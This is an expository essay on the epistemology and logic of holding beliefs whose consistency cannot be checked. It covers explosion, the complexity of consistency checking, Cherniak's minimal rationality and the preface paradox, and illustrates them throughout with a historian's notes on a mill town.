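# Can a rational agent hold beliefs it cannot verify as consistent?

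## The question and the concepts it needs

A set of sentences is consistent if all of them could be true together. Logicians since Aristotle have treated consistency as a minimum condition on thought, and many philosophers hold that a rational agent's beliefs ought to be consistent. Yet people hold far more beliefs than they have ever compared, and hardly anyone could show that all their beliefs are consistent. Whether an agent who cannot show this can be rational is a question for both epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and logic, which includes results on how much a reasoner can prove about itself.

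Suppose Ruth has spent ten years on the history of a mill town. She believes several hundred things about it, such as who owned the mill, what the weavers earned, and when the railway came. She took each from a document she had good reason to trust, but she has never gone through them all together. She believes from a newspaper that fire destroyed the mill in 1871, and from the mill's ledger that it paid full wages in 1873. The owner may have rebuilt quickly, or the ledger may belong to another mill, but she has looked for evidence of either and found none. Nothing she believes rules out a rebuilding, so she cannot derive a contradiction, but she also cannot say how the two beliefs fit together. May she go on believing both, along with everything else in her notes?

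### Belief systems and consistency

Ruth's belief system is the set of all the sentences she believes at one time. *Formal Representations of Belief*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an agent's state of belief in this way and defines consistency using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete specification of whatever features of reality matter in the context. A set is consistent if all its members are true in at least one possible world. In the logics at issue here, this means that nobody could derive a contradiction, a sentence together with its negation, from the set.

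Consistency is a weak property because a set of sentences can be consistent and still mostly false, as in a well-plotted novel. Inconsistency is more informative because an inconsistent set must contain at least one falsehood, though this alone does not show which sentences are false.

Nor does inconsistency have to lie between two beliefs. *The Normative Status of Logic*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has an example about somebody looking for a friend, which yields three sentences:

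- Ann is at the museum or at the concert.
- Ann is not at the museum.
- Ann is not at the concert.

Without the first belief, Ann may be at home; without the second, she may be at the museum; and without the third, she may be at the concert. Any two of the beliefs are therefore consistent, but all three together are not, so someone who compared them two at a time would find nothing wrong. Comparing them three at a time does not always work either. If the first belief also lists the library as a place Ann might be, and a fourth belief denies that she is there, then any three of the four are consistent but all four together are not. The same construction works for any number of places.

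Philosophical paradoxes often have this form. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an old example about justification: (1) only another justified belief can justify a belief; (2) no chain of justification is circular; (3) every such chain is finite; (4) some beliefs are justified. Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Schools of epistemology differ over which one to reject.

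### Full belief, credence and closure

Belief can be all or nothing, or it can come in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria. If she believes this outright, she has a full belief. She is also more confident of it than she is that Vienna has more inhabitants than Budapest. A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. An agent who fully believes neither a sentence nor its negation suspends judgement on it.

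The distinction matters because credences can be coherent where the corresponding full beliefs would be inconsistent. If Ann is equally likely to be at the museum, at the concert or at home, each of the three sentences about her has a probability of two thirds. A person with those credences considers each sentence more likely true than false and makes no mistake about probability. Whether anyone may fully believe all three is a separate question.

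Closure is the requirement that an agent believe everything that follows from what she believes. In an example from the philosophers Farley and Gould, Madeline believes that Matilda is not home, and that if Matilda is not home, she is at school. It seems that Madeline ought to believe that Matilda is at school.

Closure and consistency are different requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who believed every sentence would have closed but inconsistent beliefs, while Madeline's beliefs would be consistent but not closed if she stopped at her two premises. Closure implies consistency only with two further assumptions: that disbelieving a sentence is the same as believing its negation, and that nobody can believe and disbelieve the same sentence at the same time. If an agent's beliefs A₁, …, Aₙ are inconsistent, then in classical logic all of them except Aₙ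 jointly imply the negation of Aₙ. If her beliefs are also closed, she believes that negation, so by the first assumption she disbelieves Aₙ. But she also believes Aₙ, which the second assumption rules out. The argument does not apply to an agent whose beliefs are not closed.

### Why a contradiction looks disastrous

In classical logic, the standard system, a contradiction implies every sentence. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, gives a short proof traditionally credited to William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris. The proof assumes both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q" for any sentence Q, because an "or" sentence is true if either side is true. Not-P rules out the first side, so Q follows.

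An anecdote about Bertrand Russell illustrates the same point in arithmetic. A student supposedly challenged him to prove, from 1 = 0, that he was the Pope. Russell answered that 2 would then equal 1, so the set containing himself and the Pope, which has two members, would have only one, and he would be the Pope.

Paulson adds that in the usual formal systems, the step of the short proof that discards P already relies on explosion, so the proof cannot persuade someone who doubts the principle. Defining consequence by possible worlds gives the same result. Q follows from a set of sentences if Q is true in every world where all of them are true. If the set is inconsistent, there is no such world, and so no world where all the sentences are true and Q is false.

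Explosion and closure together imply that if two of Ruth's beliefs about the mill contradicted each other, she would have to believe every claim, including that the moon is a lantern and that it is not. Her beliefs would then no longer distinguish any claim from any other.

Actual reasoners do not follow explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything. *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr had electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy, but his theory also included Maxwell's equations, which implied that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists did not go on to infer every possible claim about electrons. Some logicians conclude that the logic behind such reasoning cannot be classical, and they have built paraconsistent logics, in which explosion does not hold. Their view has precedent,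 since nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted the principle.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman offers a different solution that keeps classical logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, logic describes which sentences imply which, while a theory of reasoning covers how people should change their minds. In an ordinary case, someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, may discover that q is absurd. She can then give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting q. Bohr's example fits either account, since physicists might have been using a weaker logic or might have declined to draw some of the conclusions that classical logic allows. On both accounts, the damage an inconsistency does depends on what the reasoner does with it.

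### Five situations

Ruth's trouble with the fire and the ledger is one way of holding beliefs without having verified their consistency. There are others, and the question in its short form runs five of them together:

1. Her beliefs are consistent and she has not checked them. The owner did rebuild in 1872, every document is accurate, and only the comparison is missing.
2. Her beliefs are inconsistent and nobody has noticed. One notebook records that the millowner Josiah Hale died in 1869, another that Hale signed the deed of sale in person, and another that the signing took place in 1870. She believes all of it and has never had the three notebooks open on the same evening.
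3. She suspects an inconsistency that she cannot locate. A careful colleague reads the notebooks and tells her that the dates cannot all be right, but he loses his list before she sees it.
4. Two beliefs seem to clash, and she can neither reconcile them nor derive a contradiction. This is how she stands with the fire and the ledger.
5. She has derived a contradiction. She lays the notebooks side by side and sees that Hale would have had to sign a deed after his death.

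An unreconciled belief is one that an agent cannot see how to fit with her others, whether or not they really conflict. A recognised inconsistency is an inconsistency that she has derived or that somebody has shown her. Ruth would have had one earlier if her colleague had kept his list.

Some of these differences are in the beliefs themselves, and others are in what Ruth knows about them. Consistent notebooks that she hasn't checked look the same to her as inconsistent ones whose flaw she has missed. Anyone who thinks rationality depends only on what an agent can tell from her own perspective must therefore judge her the same way in both cases, while someone who thinks inconsistency is a fault even when unnoticed will judge her differently. A suspicion of inconsistency doesn't settle whether the notebooks are inconsistent either, since the colleague may have misread a date.

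A person can recognise that her beliefs are inconsistent without believing a contradiction. Ruth believes three sentences about Hale that cannot all be true, but she need not believe the one long sentence that joins them with "and", which is false in every possible world. Agglomeration is the principle that if it is rational to believe p and rational to believe q, then it is rational to believe "p and q". It would take Ruth from her separate beliefs to the long one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute this principle, partly because of the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake.

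### Being consistent, believing it and proving it

Whether a belief system is consistent does not depend on what its owner thinks. Ruth may never have asked whether her beliefs are consistent. If she comes to believe that they are, she has acquired one more belief, which may be false. To verify their consistency, she must establish it by a proof or a completed search. It takes only a moment to verify that the first two sentences about Ann are consistent, because both are true if Ann is at the concert.

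People can believe that their beliefs are consistent when they are not. Russell found a famous example in set theory. He derived a contradiction from the principle, which seems obvious, that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. If the condition is not being a member of oneself, the set of everything that meets it is a member of itself if and only if it is not. People who had accepted the principle until then held inconsistent beliefs, and presumably took them to be consistent.

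Believing a claim is also different from proving it. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still thought that people could know without proof that arithmetic is consistent.

A proof is also only as reliable as its premises. If Ruth's beliefs are inconsistent, then by explosion they imply every sentence, including the sentence that they are consistent. So she could derive that sentence from her beliefs even if it were false.

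### Ideal and bounded reasoners

Ruth is a bounded reasoner, meaning that she has limited time and memory and can take only a limited number of reasoning steps. She reads perhaps forty pages in an evening and has forgotten some of them by morning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* observes that the importance of such limits for philosophical theory is disputed, though their existence is not.

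Most formal models of belief require an agent to take the same attitude to any two logically equivalent sentences. This makes her logically omniscient, meaning that she sees at once everything her beliefs imply. She always sees whether her beliefs are consistent, so she could not have most of Ruth's difficulties.

Carr (2022) argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that standards for such a being also apply to human beings like Ruth, who fall short of them. In her account, the ideal "ought" and the bounded "ought" rank states of belief in the same order but hold different circumstances fixed. She compares them to two statements about a library user. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. Given that it is twenty to six and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and neither replaces the other. Similarly, it may be true that Ruth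 ought to have consistent beliefs and also that, given how little she can check, she ought not to suspend judgement while she finishes checking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several examples that support holding an agent's limits fixed from the start. A belief that one is wearing blue socks implies that one is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, along with infinitely many other useless sentences. If rationality required closure, a person would have to fill her memory with them. The axioms of arithmetic may also imply an interesting theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. If "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to believe that theorem merely because it follows from axioms she believes. The shortest proof that a set of beliefs is inconsistent may be just as long.

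Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, adds that time and effort matter even when an agent is able to do something. A healthy person could walk from Oxford to London, but it might still be irrational not to take the train. He leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it depends on human limits, though he leaves open that there is also an ideal kind. Carr objects that judgements based on human limits depend on convention and on which limits the speaker has in mind. Thorstad replies that bounded rationality doesn't require these conventions, because one can ask which ways of thinking would make an agent's beliefs most accurate, given what she can do. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues, in reply to Carr, that results about idealised agents need confirming in other settings before anyone treats them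 as robust.

The answer may also depend on whether one is judging Ruth's beliefs or how she arrived at them. Suppose she read carefully, cross-checked as much as she could, and still ended up with the three incompatible entries about Hale. The economist Herbert Simon's account of rational procedure suggests that beliefs are as rational as the inquiry that produced them, in which case her beliefs about Hale are rational until she notices the clash. On Thorstad's reading, beliefs and inquiries need separate assessment, so her beliefs could be irrational even if her inquiry was faultless.

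## How hard it is to check a set of beliefs for consistency

Suppose Ruth decides to check whether her notes on the mill are consistent. If she can write her beliefs in propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table will always give her the right answer. She picks out the atomic sentences, which contain no smaller sentences, and lists every combination of true and false for them, one per row. If at least one row makes all her beliefs true, they are consistent. Notes on logic from the University of Miami recommend testing a set of axioms this way before asking what follows from them.

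The three beliefs about Ann contain two atomic sentences, so their table has four rows:

| Ann is at the museum | Ann is at the concert | She is at one or the other | She is not at the museum | She is not at the concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true |

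The last three columns are the beliefs. Every row makes at least one of them false, so they are inconsistent.

Each extra atomic sentence doubles the number of rows in the truth table, because every row splits into one where the new sentence is true and one where it is false. A table for n independent atomic sentences has 2ⁿ rows. Ten sentences need 1,024 rows, twenty need about a million, and a hundred need about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion rows a second would take about 4 × 10¹³ years to get through the table for a hundred sentences, which is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more sentences in the same time.

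In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) imagined a machine that checks the rows of a truth table at close to the physical limit of speed. It checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ rows a second. If it had run for twenty billion years, which Cherniak took to be the age of the universe, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. A truth table for 138 independent sentences has more than 3 × 10⁴¹. On the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, the machine could not have finished the table for even 137 sentences.

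Ruth has several hundred beliefs about one town and far more about other things. Cherniak estimated that a human mind holds roughly 2.3 million items, not counting perceptual and motor skills. Over two million of these are memories of events, assuming that a person learns something new every waking minute and forgets nine tenths of it. The rest are words, concepts, general facts and goals. These figures are guesses, and many of the items are not beliefs, but the estimate could be a thousand times too high and still leave far more than 138.

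### Whether there is a faster method

A truth table is often a slow way to check consistency, so the time it takes does not measure how hard the problem itself is. In Ann's case, if she is not at the museum, she must be at the concert, which contradicts the third belief. With a hundred places instead of two, the same reasoning would take about a hundred steps, while the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

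Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require, and it measures a problem by the most efficient method for solving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, researchers usually count a problem as feasible if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n², which is only 10,000 when n is 100. The class of these polynomial-time problems is called P.

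Nobody knows whether checking propositional beliefs for consistency is in P. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, or SAT. It also comes up in planning, for example when conference organisers want to know whether a timetable can meet every demand. SAT belongs to NP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. If somebody gave Ruth a row that made all her beliefs true, she could confirm it by going through her beliefs one at a time, but finding that row herself might take a very long time.

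Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, which means that SAT is in NP and that an efficient procedure can turn any other problem in NP into a case of SAT. A polynomial-time method for checking consistency would therefore solve many problems for which researchers have sought such a method for decades without success, such as deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance. Most computer scientists take this long failure as strong evidence that no such method exists, but no one has proved it. Researchers do sometimes find fast methods for old problems. Mathematicians had long studied how to tell whether a number is prime before a polynomial-time method appeared in 2004.

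### Beliefs about everyone and everything

Some inconsistencies do not show up in a truth table. Suppose Ruth believes that every owner of the mill died before 1870, that Hale owned the mill, and that Hale did not die before 1870. In propositional logic, "every owner of the mill died before 1870" is an atomic sentence with no connection to Hale, so one row of the table makes all three beliefs true. Detecting the conflict requires first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some".

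First-order consistency is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every set of sentences whether it is consistent, even with unlimited time. This follows from Alonzo Church's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every set of premises and every sentence, whether the sentence follows from the premises. A sentence follows from some premises exactly when the premises together with its negation are inconsistent, so a general test for consistency would also decide what follows from what. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of what this meant for philosophers' ideal reasoners, who can always tell what follows from their beliefs, which no algorithm can do.

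If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, a systematic search for a contradiction will eventually find one. If the set is consistent, the search may go on forever. Suppose Ruth believes that the mill has had at least one owner and that every owner bought it from an earlier one. A search for a contradiction might never end, because none follows from these beliefs. A program that tried longer and longer finite lists of owners would never finish either, because no finite list makes both beliefs true. A logician can see that an infinite series of owners stretching back in time would make them both true, but because consistency is undecidable, no single procedure can replace that kind of insight in every case. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on reasoners who are uncertain about logic, concludes that a reasoner can compute whether truth values for finitely many sentences are propositionally consistent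 with a finite set of sentences, "but that's about it".

Undecidability matters less for Ruth's notes than for her beliefs about numbers. If the mill had two hundred weavers and she has all their names, she can replace "every weaver rented a cottage" with a separate sentence about each one. She then has a large propositional problem, which she could solve in principle. She cannot do this with a belief about every number.

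### Whether credences are easier to check

Ruth would still face this problem if she gave her beliefs different credences instead of fully believing them all. Credences have to be coherent, meaning that they must obey the laws of probability, and checking coherence is at least as hard as checking consistency. If Ruth gives every sentence in a set a credence of 1, her credences are coherent only if the sentences are consistent, so a general test for coherence would also be a test for consistency.

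Lower credences don't remove the problem. Suppose an agent gives each of the three sentences about Ann a credence of 0.9, and so a 0.1 chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false can then be no more than 0.3. But the three cannot all be true, so that chance should be 1. The agent has to see that the sentences are inconsistent before she can see that her credences are incoherent.

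For propositional sentences, checking coherence is also no harder in kind than checking consistency, since it is NP-complete, like SAT. If credences in n sentences are coherent, some assignment of probabilities to at most n + 1 possible worlds produces them. For credences of two thirds in the sentences about Ann, three equally likely worlds are enough. Such an assignment is easy to check once someone has found it, so the problem is in NP.

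Dantas (2016), in *Almost Ideal*, compared the running times of two ways of reasoning under uncertainty. He simulated agents exploring a cave that contained pits, a monster and gold. A breeze indicated a nearby pit, and a stench indicated that the monster was nearby. One agent calculated probabilities, while the other used defeasible reasoning, which draws conclusions and withdraws them if contrary evidence turns up. Over a thousand trials at each cave size, both agents scored about two thirds of the maximum. The defeasible agent's running time grew polynomially with cave size, while the probabilistic agent's grew exponentially.

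The probabilistic agent was slow partly because it had to consider combinations of possible pits. In one arrangement, its table had 512 (2⁹) rows. Where the cave split into two independent parts, two tables of 32 rows each were enough. This was a single game, and an agent that only estimated the probabilities might have been faster. But the simulation gives no reason to think that replacing full beliefs with credences saves work, and it suggests that the amount of work depends heavily on how far a problem breaks into separate parts.

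### Hard cases and ordinary cases

One might object that these results are about worst cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a method's worst-case running time as the longest it takes on any input of a given size. A method may therefore count as exponential because of a few very difficult inputs, even if it handles the rest quickly. Programs called SAT solvers settle many practical problems with thousands of atomic sentences, for example in circuit design. A typical solver tries a truth value for one atomic sentence and works out what else must then be true or false. If it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values responsible so that it does not try it again.

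The objection does show that truth-table figures are a poor guide to how long Ruth would need. Most of her beliefs concern different people and different years, and a solver might well check them in seconds. But she could not be sure of this in advance, because some short sets of sentences are too hard for solvers. Suppose thirty guests must each have their own room in a hotel with twenty-nine rooms. Anyone can see by counting that this is impossible. Written in propositional logic, the problem needs only 870 atomic sentences, one for each pairing of guest and room. Yet mathematicians have proved that resolution, the form of inference most solvers rely on, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of guests.

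Ruth would also have to write out her beliefs in symbols before a solver could check them. The entries about Hale conflict only because dead people do not sign deeds, which she has always believed but never written down. Cherniak reports the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's estimate that encoding the common knowledge behind a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles would take about 300 programmer-years. The estimate dates from the 1980s, and software could now do some of the work, but someone would still have to check the translation. A solver can therefore verify the parts of Ruth's belief system that she manages to write out, which may be large, but not all of it.

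### How much consistency a believer needs

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) calls the situation of any bounded reasoner the finitary predicament. Even a creature that could compute with the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would face this predicament.

Cherniak asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all. He starts from the fact that people predict one another's behaviour by working out what the other person believes and wants. For example, in one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", expecting the opponent to run for the photograph. The plan depends on the opponent wanting to keep the photograph, believing that fire would destroy it, and inferring that it needs to be rescued.

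To have a given set of beliefs and desires, according to Cherniak, an agent must meet two conditions of minimal rationality:

- She would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from her beliefs that seem likely to help her get what she wants.
- If inconsistencies arose in her beliefs, she would remove some of them, but not necessarily all.

Suppose someone is said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she will drown if the dam breaks. She wants to live, but she never concludes that she is in danger and never leaves. Cherniak says that if she fails like this in every case, she does not have those beliefs. To have them, she must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given those beliefs, because a creature that acted at random would eventually do something that fit any given set of beliefs.

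He argues for the second condition by ruling out the alternatives. One is to require no consistency at all, so that a person believes whatever she would assent to. But if Holmes's opponent could have any number of inconsistent beliefs, Holmes could not predict anything from the opponent's belief that fire destroys photographs, because the opponent might also believe that it does not, and act on that.

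The other extreme is to require a believer to remove every inconsistency. Cherniak gives three reasons against this. First, people do not stop crediting someone with beliefs because two of them conflict. Second, if they did, they would have to stop explaining human behaviour in terms of beliefs, because a creature could meet the requirement only if it found much of mathematics trivial or was extremely cautious about what it believed. Third, trying to meet the requirement would be irrational, because a person usually has better things to do than look for every inconsistency. Since neither extreme works, the right requirement must lie between them.

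The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked what could set a standard of rationality between nothing and perfection. Cherniak answers that the psychology of the particular creature sets it. For human beings, it matters how difficult an inference is and whether the person is thinking about the relevant beliefs at the same time. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) argues that people store beliefs in separate compartments and may never compare them, which helps explain why inconsistencies survive.

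Cherniak (1981) argues that a rational agent must be able to make some inferences, but need not be able to make any particular one. *The Universality of Logic* argues instead that every rational creature has certain logical abilities, whatever its psychology. If that is right, Cherniak's case against requiring perfect consistency would still hold, since a creature could have all those abilities and fail to notice that Ruth's notebooks contradict each other.

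The argument from prediction also leaves open whether a believer is rational. Ruth passes the test for being a believer even though three of her beliefs about Hale conflict. Cherniak has a stricter standard for what he calls pragmatic rationality. Under it, a person ought to make all the sound inferences that are feasible for her and seem useful given her beliefs and desires, but she need not make any others. This standard would require Ruth to make the consistency checks that are feasible and seem useful.

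### Whether intractability cancels the duty

Cherniak uses the principle that "ought" implies "can" to excuse people from inferences that would take them too long. The same reasoning seems to apply to consistency. Ruth cannot check whether all her beliefs are consistent, so she is not obliged to.

This argument rules out a duty to verify consistency, but not a duty to be consistent. Ruth's beliefs might be consistent even if she hasn't checked them, as they would be if the owner rebuilt the mill in 1872 and all her sources were accurate. She could also make sure they were consistent by believing very little. If her only belief about the mill were that it burned down in 1871, she could check her beliefs about it in a moment. She would have to give up nearly everything she has learned about the town, but "ought implies can" does not rule out requiring this, since she could do it. An objection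 to the requirement has to rest on what she would lose.

A defender of the argument could reply that "can" means more than this. Someone who does not know a safe's combination is physically able to dial the right numbers, but she cannot open the safe in the sense that matters when her employer orders her to. Ruth cannot keep a large body of beliefs consistent in that same sense, because she has no reliable way to do so. This is a good reason to deny that she has a duty to be consistent whatever else she believes.

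Intractability is a weaker reason to deny that inconsistency is a fault in her beliefs. Ruth also has no reliable way of making all her beliefs true. Nobody would blame her for a false belief based on a forged ledger, but the belief would still be mistaken. If consistency is a standard like truth, intractability excuses her for falling short of it but does not remove the standard. Cherniak similarly allows that a believer could be open to criticism for a type of inconsistency and still be rational, given her practical limits. This also fits Carr's view that an ideal "ought" and a bounded one can both apply to the same person.

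The excuse does not help Ruth decide which checks to make. Working out the best use of her time would also take time, and if she had to reason about how to spend that time too, she would never start. Cherniak concludes that people must choose many of their inferences by habit or by mechanisms that involve no reasoning. The philosopher Millgram suggests that arguments from computational hardness are often misconceived, because they address a question that makes sense for a hardware designer but not for someone who is the hardware. Ruth cannot redesign her memory, but she can decide how to keep her notes, for instance by listing every dated event on one sheet.

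Ruth can compare three dates about Hale in a minute, even though checking sets of sentences for consistency is NP-complete in general. Once she starts writing about the sale of the mill, that comparison is both feasible and obviously useful, so by Cherniak's standard she ought to make it, however hard it would be to check all her beliefs.

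## Believing that some of one's own beliefs are false: the preface paradox

Suppose Ruth compares her notebooks and finds that Hale signed the deed in 1868, not 1870, which resolves the contradiction about his death. She then publishes her research as a book of 300 claims, each checked against a good source. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that at least one claim in this book is false.

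Makinson (1965) introduced this kind of case in *The Paradox of the Preface*, taking his example from Raymond Wilder's textbook on the foundations of mathematics. Wilder wrote that the errors "to be found herein" were not his colleagues' fault. This admitted that there were some, whereas the usual statement that any remaining errors are the author's own does not. Wilder was right, since a 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

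Applied to Ruth, the argument has three premises:

1. She rationally believes each of the 300 claims, because she has good evidence for each.
2. She rationally believes that at least one of the 300 is false, because her earlier books all contained mistakes.
3. These 301 beliefs cannot all be true.

Ruth is therefore rational in holding inconsistent beliefs. She also knows that they are inconsistent, because the preface sentence denies that the 300 claims are all true. Doris Olin, in *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability* (2002), calls the traditional view that inconsistent beliefs are always unreasonable "the conservative position". If Makinson's premises are right, that view is false even when the believer recognises the inconsistency.

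Ruth cannot use the inconsistency to find her mistake. If she sets aside the preface sentence, the 300 claims could all be true, assuming the book does not contradict itself. If she sets aside any one claim, the other 299 and the preface sentence could all be true, because the claim she set aside might be the false one. As with the places where Ann might be, the whole set is inconsistent but every smaller part of it is consistent, so Ruth will never find a contradiction by checking only part of the book against the preface.

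### How likely a mistake is

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.99 in each of the 300 claims, and the claims are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the probability of a mistake in another. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The preface sentence therefore has a probability of about 0.95, and the expected number of mistakes is three.

The probability that the book contains a mistake depends on how independent the claims are. If every claim came from one ledger, so that all 300 were true or all were false, the expected number of mistakes would still be three, but the probability of a book without mistakes would be 0.99. Ruth would have no good reason to write the preface sentence. She used many sources, so her book is much closer to the independent case.

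These numbers support Makinson's premises if full belief requires only a high credence, as it does on threshold accounts of belief. The best known of these is the Lockean thesis, on which it is rational to believe a sentence if and only if it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it. If the threshold is 0.95, Ruth may believe each of the 300 claims and also the preface sentence, whose probability is just over 0.95.

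### Giving up agglomeration

If Ruth may combine her beliefs by agglomeration, she may rationally believe the single sentence that joins all 300 claims with "and". But she also believes that this sentence is false, so she would be rational in believing both a sentence and its negation. Many philosophers therefore reject agglomeration.

Henry Kyburg had already done so in 1961 because of a similar problem about lotteries. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so it is rational to believe that it will. The same is true of every other ticket. By agglomeration, it is rational to believe that all 100 will lose. But it is also rational to believe that one will win, and joining these two beliefs gives a contradiction.

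The threshold account explains where this argument goes wrong. The probability that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is 0.98, which is already below the threshold, and each further ticket lowers it until it reaches zero. Similarly, with a threshold of 0.95, Ruth may join five of her claims, which have a probability of about 0.951 of all being true, but not six, for which the probability is about 0.941. Kyburg concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true, but never to believe a contradiction.

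David Christensen argues against agglomeration in *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004; reviewed in Talbott 2005). His target is deductive cogency, the requirement that an agent's beliefs be both consistent and closed under deduction. He imagines a historian, Professor X, who has just published a book and believes every claim in it. X believes that all earlier books in his field contained errors, and he expects reviewers to find errors in new books by two colleagues who he thinks check details more carefully than he does. Yet deductive cogency requires him to believe that his own book contains no errors.

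Christensen then adds a large cash prize for any book in which nobody finds an error within a year. X would now have to believe that he will win, and plan accordingly. He might turn down a good deal on a used car because he believes he will soon be able to afford his dream car. This is hard to accept even for someone who finds agglomeration obvious in the abstract.

But giving up agglomeration alone does not solve the paradox. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, prove that it returns if a reasoner may use modus ponens, the rule that takes her from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". Suppose a book makes only three claims, A, B and C. The preface sentence is then equivalent to "if A, then if B, then not C". The author believes A and B, so she can apply modus ponens twice and infer "not C", even though she also believes C. The same reasoning works for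 300 claims. Anyone who solves the paradox by rejecting agglomeration must therefore restrict every rule that draws a conclusion from several beliefs at once.

Lissia and Sprenger keep some of this reasoning by restricting agglomeration. On their version, someone who believes A and believes B may believe "A and B" unless she already believes that it is false. Ruth can then join many of her claims, but not all of them, because she believes the statement in her preface that they are not all true. Lissia and Sprenger restrict modus ponens in a similar way.

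Their proposal could let Ruth believe a sentence that is almost certainly false. If the threshold is 0.95, she must reject any conjunction with a probability below 0.05. The conjunction of her first 298 claims has a probability just above that, so if she adds them one at a time, the rule need not stop her from believing it. Lissia and Sprenger accept that their rule can lead to beliefs with credences below the threshold, and think this is reasonable because the rule lets people reason from several beliefs together. That benefit seems too small to justify such a belief in Ruth's case, since she could do most of her work as a historian with arguments from a few claims at a time.

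### Keeping consistency

Makinson himself offered a tentative solution that stays closer to the conservative position. He thought his example shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but not that the whole set is. This implies that the author must change some of her beliefs if she is to have a rational set, a consequence he called "perhaps unwelcome."

It is hard to see which beliefs Ruth could change. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, considers a similar case in which friends each write a fact in a visitors' book and the last one writes that an earlier entry is wrong. For a reader of the book, rejecting the last entry would be dogmatic, rejecting a few of the others would be arbitrary, and rejecting all of the others would be far too sceptical. Rejecting only the false entry would be ideal, but the reader does not know which it is.

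Some philosophers say that Ruth should weaken the preface sentence. A. R. Lacey proposed that modesty requires only "Probably there are errors in my book", which is consistent with every claim in the book. Williams (2018), in *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right*, replies that this changes the example, because authors do make the stronger statement. John Passmore, for instance, wrote in the preface to his history of philosophy that "This book contains a large number of errors". Ruth's evidence also seems strong enough for the stronger statement. If ten earlier books with mistakes are not enough, we can imagine that she has written a hundred. Anyone who denies that she can then believe the preface sentence will find it hard to explain how she can believe other things on the basis of past experience.

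Others say that the evidence for the preface sentence should weaken Ruth's belief in each claim. Christopher New argues that it lowers the probability of every claim equally. Williams answers that any reduction might be tiny. Ruth's evidence that the mill paid full wages in 1873 is a ledger, and finding mistakes in her earlier books hardly makes that ledger less reliable. With a credence of 0.99 in each claim, she already allows for about three mistakes, so she may have already taken into account everything in the preface sentence.

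Ryan (1991) argues in *Rational Belief in the Impossible* that one can rationally hold an inconsistent set of beliefs, but not a set that one knows to be inconsistent. On this view, Ruth could rationally have held all three beliefs before she noticed the clash over Hale's death, but not afterwards. Williams reports that Ryan applied this to the preface in another work of the same year, arguing that an author's evidence supports only the claim that her book might contain an error. That claim is compatible with everything in the book being true, so the author has no known inconsistency to resolve.

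Ryan's position fits the Hale case well, but Littlejohn has an example that makes it hard to accept for large sets. Suppose you receive 100 letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different person's death. Your credence in each report is 0.95, so you expect five to be false. Littlejohn thinks you may still believe them all, and that denying this would lead to scepticism. Then a reliable source tells you that exactly one report is false. On Ryan's view, you can no longer rationally believe them all. But your credence in each report should rise to 0.99, because you now expect one mistake instead of five. It would be odd if evidence that made each belief more likely to be true also made it irrational to hold them all.

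If the reports are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is about 0.006 before the source speaks, so you are already more than 99 per cent sure that your beliefs contain a mistake. A defender of Ryan's position therefore has to say that the last step, from near certainty to full belief in a mistake, is decisive.

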